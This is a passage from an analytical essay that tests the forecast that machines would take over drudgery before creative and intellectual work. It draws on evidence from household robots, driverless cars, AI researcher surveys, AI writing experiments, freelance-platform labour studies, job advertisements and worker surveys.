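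Robots are further behind with dishes. Figure's robot could load and unload a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it was about 40% slower than a person. It could not handle forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

In the more recent September test in 30 homes, Hart reports that the robots made the bed successfully 67% of the time but tidied away all the toys only 40% of the time. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026) describes a demonstration in which folding four towels took more than five minutes. Slowness matters less at home than in a factory, since the owner can go out while the robot works. Reliability matters more, and Rivière and Denain think a robot that managed laundry and cleaning more than 90% of the time could find a large market even at about $20,000.

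Companies are already selling robots at that price and below. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) covers Isaac 1, which is offered for $7,999 or $449 a month to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. The article compares it with NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X. But a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls NEO, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

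The same is true of a cleaning service in San Francisco, where selected customers of Tau Robotics pay $30 an hour, usually for two humanoid robots. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person in a central location operates each robot, with some help from AI. Joanna Maciejewska, who wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes, might be happy with such a service because she would not be doing the cleaning. But another person would still be doing it remotely, so the service is weak evidence that machines have learned to clean. Recordings of the cleaning could eventually help train robots that work alone.

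Driverless taxis are much further along, as Waymo's weekly ride numbers show. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune in November, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Unusual situations still cause trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

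### What AI researchers expected

A fair judgment of the forecast has to include the views of people who were doing the research, not only those of its most quotable believers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of such people. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences when various achievements would become feasible, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached a 50% chance.

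| Achievement | Year with a 50% chance, according to the 2016 survey | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Late: robots are still slower |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Reached early, by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Partly there: some driverless trucks are in use |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | About 2027 | Not due yet |
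| Work in retail | 2031 | Not due yet |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not due yet |

In this list the researchers put laundry first and the bestseller last, with the pop song after truck driving. This order roughly matches the forecast that machines would take the drudgery first, although the researchers also expected good school essays slightly before driverless trucks. Their date for laundry was at least four years too early. Their largest error was about intellectual work. They did not expect AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and on its own until about 2059, more than thirty years after the proofs of 2026.

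The forecast for truck driving is harder to judge. Narayanan mentions self-driving trucks already on the road, and Rivière and Denain report thousands of autonomous haulage trucks in mines and similar sites. But the survey counted a job as automated only when machines could do all of it better and more cheaply than people, and neither example shows that for truck driving. The forecast for retail work has five years left, but a robot that can't keep up with a shop assistant at folding clothes does not yet meet that standard.

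These dates are uncertain because they shifted by decades with the wording of the question. The researchers gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task within 45 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they said 122 years, even though the two questions mean almost the same thing.

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He was impressed at first, because about as many achievements had come early as late. Then he looked at a repeat of the survey from the summer of 2022, in which the researchers expected laundry folding in 2027. That was about five years away, and in 2016 researchers had expected it in between five and six years. Alexander suspects that people pick a delay that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever year it is, and the laundry answers fit his suspicion well.

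The date for the bestseller, by contrast, moved earlier. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a survey from late 2019 in which 296 researchers gave a 50% chance of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. Their date for the 2016 survey is 2059, rather than the published 2049, because they combined the old answers by a new method. The change is more striking because the 2016 question asked when such a book would be feasible, while the 2019 question asked when a machine would actually have produced one. The 2019 survey came three years before ChatGPT, but Zhang and colleagues think the researchers may have been reacting to progress in language models.

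## Have image and text generators taken creative and intellectual work first?

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had writers with postgraduate training and AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 creative-writing students and members of the public compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which ones AI had written.

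When the models had only instructions and examples, the students strongly preferred the human writers, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 would mean no preference). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the students preferred its writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. So a model can beat a trained writer over a page or so, at least when imitating someone else's style. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could invent a style or sustain a plot for 300 pages.

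The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance jobs, which are what clients usually pay for. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. The projects include graphic design, architecture, animation and audio, as well as data analysis and web applications (Import AI, 2026).

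The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the best system in mid-2026, though some of that rise may come from better software around the models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%. The score rose sharply in thirteen months, but the professional still did better on most projects. Because the overall score combines animation with data analysis, it doesn't show whether AI learned to do the creative projects before the dull ones.

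Mathematics is the clearest case of intellectual work that machines reached early. In November 2026, a month after the Unique Games proof, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI appeared, as did OpenAI's solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization. Altman had once expected machines to prove theorems well after they learned to drive trucks.

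Models have done less well at research that has no proof to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which will make it hard for them to improve their own reports.

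### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

Economists have studied freelancing websites to see whether clients have stopped paying people for such work. Contracts on these sites are short, so a client who starts using ChatGPT can stop hiring writers within weeks.

The studies compare work that a new AI tool can do with work that it can't, before and after the tool's release. Suppose postings for writing fall from 1,000 a week to 700, while postings for video editing fall from 1,000 to 900. A weak economy might explain the fall in video editing, and it would probably have hurt writing too. If writing had fallen only as much as video editing, it would have had 900 postings, so the researchers would attribute only the drop from 900 to 700, or 22%, to ChatGPT. This is reasonable only if the two kinds of work would have moved together without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can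 check whether they moved together before its release.

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) used this method on a large platform. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to the comparison group. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. In Demirci and colleagues' 2024 working paper, the relative falls were 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

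The study's "manual-intensive" comparison group consists of data entry, video services and audio services, none of which is physical work. The study therefore can't show that creative work went before physical drudgery. It does show that postings for writing fell more than those for data entry, which is tedious desk work. If ChatGPT caused part of the fall in data-entry postings, the comparison understates its effect on writing.

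In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided more than three million job postings into 116 narrow kinds of work. They had a language model label each kind as replaceable by ChatGPT, helped by it or unaffected, and people checked its answers. Postings for replaceable work fell by 7%, and by 25% relative to unaffected work, where postings rose. The loss was concentrated in jobs lasting up to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning work grew by 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

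Among the narrow categories of writing, the largest falls were 59% for the "About Us" pages of websites and 52% for property descriptions. Economists class this as creative work, and someone does have to compose it, but few aspiring writers want to do it. Some of the apparent loss of creative work is therefore also a loss of drudgery.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the job histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork rather than job postings. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers who offered writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields and earned 5.2% less. The results for designers and artists after the release of image generators were almost the same, at 2.1% and 5.2%. The average freelancer in the study made around $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss came to about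 $10 a month.

That is much smaller than the 21% fall in postings, but the two studies count different things. Demirci and colleagues counted postings, as few as a quarter of which led to a hire. Hui and colleagues counted jobs that people got, but only for freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023. Their data left out anyone who had already given up and closed an account, so the real loss was probably larger. They also could not see work that freelancers found elsewhere, which may have offset some of the loss.

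Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that freelancers with the best records lost more jobs and income than others in the same occupation. This fits Frey and Osborne's expectation that established creators would earn less once AI helped newcomers catch up.

### Cheaper logos

Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs did, which suggests that the average job also paid less. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) gives some idea of how this happens. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025, of whom 21 used generative AI in their own work and 16 thought it was replacing freelance work. One had belonged to a community with an unwritten minimum price of five dollars for a logo, but people were now designing them for one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then template websites and AI, and he had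 left design for academic writing.

Another freelancer described clients who offered her less and said, "I can do this with AI, too." That belief can lower the price even if the client is wrong or never tries it. The interviews show how a price can fall but not how often this happens, since only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly.

Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs that remained on the platform they studied were more complex and paid better, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both can be true, because the average can rise when low-paid jobs disappear. If the five-dollar logos disappear and the thousand-dollar branding projects stay, the average price of a design job rises, even though nobody gets a better price for the same logo.

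The work freelancers are paid to do may also be changing. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews with freelancers who say that clients now generate a draft themselves, notice something wrong with it, and hire a person to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through the same change earlier, when agencies began sending them machine translations to repair. Rajpal doesn't measure how common the change is. Where it happens, the machine does the part of the job that Maciejewska wanted to keep, and the person gets a new chore.

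### Clerical work shrank too

The studies with comparison groups stop in 2023, when image generators still had trouble with hands. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, gives each kind of work's share of all postings on Upwork. The last column of the table is calculated from its figures.

| Kind of work | Share of postings, first half of 2026 | Change from first half of 2025, in percentage points | Change relative to the 2025 share |
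|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.09% | −0.30 | −22% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.20% | −0.19 | −6% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 3.80% | −0.16 | −4% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Content writing lost the largest proportion of its share, as the earlier studies suggested. But data entry and transcription came next, losing about twice as large a proportion as art and illustration. Bookkeepers and virtual assistants, who do much of the office drudgery that people hoped machines would take, also lost share. Video and animation gained share, although AI can now generate video. Within programming, web development lost 1.98 points and mobile development gained 2.27. These changes don't clearly show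 creative work going first and dull work later.

ChatGPT does not explain every loss. Content writing made up 14% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, so it is plausible that people now use it to draft their own blog posts. Data entry made up only 0.37%, and other software may have contributed more to its decline. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 followed the simple pattern in which work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share and other work gained it, but 20 did not.

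For the year covered by the table, the report gives only shares of postings, and a shrinking share doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. If all postings doubled, content writing could lose a third of its share and still have more postings than before. Between 2023 and 2025, however, content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings on Upwork overall.

Both companies also have an interest in showing that AI creates larger projects for freelancers, since OpenAI sells the software and Upwork makes money when clients hire people. One of their more favorable findings is that fixed budgets are 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same kind. But their own figures suggest that the projects are mostly bigger rather than better paid, because hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher, while people hired by the hour work about 41% more hours. Still, the companies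 also published an unflattering result, a fall of nearly a third in content writing's share, and there is no obvious reason to doubt the counts.

### Why employees may fare differently

A freelancer often sells a single task, such as one logo or one product description, and loses the whole job if the client can get it from a machine. Employees usually have other tasks to do. The Brookings summary makes this point about its own evidence, adding that employment contracts change slowly and that early effects of AI might not appear in ordinary job statistics. Data from freelance platforms can therefore help show which tasks clients will hand to a machine, but it is a poor guide to how many employees will lose their jobs.

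In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. He was largely right about AI's ability to read scans, but wrong to expect that it would replace radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that radiologists are in greater demand than before. An ageing population needs more scans, and somebody still has to compare each one with the patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

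The best evidence on demand for employees' creative skills comes from job advertisements. In *Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market*, Wang, Baksy and colleagues (2025) analysed 168 million British vacancies from 2016 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, employers asked more often for creativity and for AI skills. They also asked more often for the two together, especially in highly skilled jobs in places with many creative firms. One of the researchers, Hasan Bakhshi, had worked with Frey and Osborne on their 2015 study of creative occupations, and the vacancy results fit that study better than any of the evidence from freelance platforms does.

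The evidence from job advertisements is weaker than it looks, because employers ask for creativity in all sorts of jobs. A firm might ask for it when hiring a marketing manager who will use AI in place of two illustrators. Advertisements also don't show how many people kept their jobs, and the losses may begin with people who are never hired. One of Hasan's interviewees, a web developer at a software company, said that junior positions had gone and that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people. That is one man's account of his industry, but an advertisement for the senior designer would count as demand for creativity without showing that the junior positions had gone.

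### Which tasks would people give up?

People still quote one figure to show that AI takes the enjoyable part of a job, but it should not count as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that 82% of materials scientists at one company became less satisfied with their work after the company gave them an AI tool that took over much of the work of thinking up new materials. For several months this was the most striking evidence for the claim. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal.

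For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well from their own occupations, 171 in all, on qualities such as creativity, happiness and pointlessness. After checking that language models agreed reasonably well with the workers, they used the models to estimate how workers would rate 10,131 tasks. The tasks most exposed to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks involved more contact with other people.

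This supports the complaint that AI threatens the pleasant part of desk work, but Ranjit and colleagues counted a task as "exposed" if it ranked in the top quarter of an index based on patents, which show only what inventors hoped to do. The study also covered only tasks that people do on a computer. The results therefore compare some desk work with other desk work, and can't show that AI affects enjoyable work more than physical drudgery.

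For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers about which tasks they wanted to hand over. The survey covered 844 tasks done on computers. Workers favoured automating 46% of them, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free time for higher-value work. In arts, design and media, they favoured automating only 17% of tasks.

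People in creative jobs mostly want to keep their tasks, while the office chores that others would gladly give up include the kind of clerical work that is also shrinking on Upwork. But the survey asked workers, and on a freelance platform clients decide whether to hire someone, with no particular reason to care whether a designer enjoys the work.
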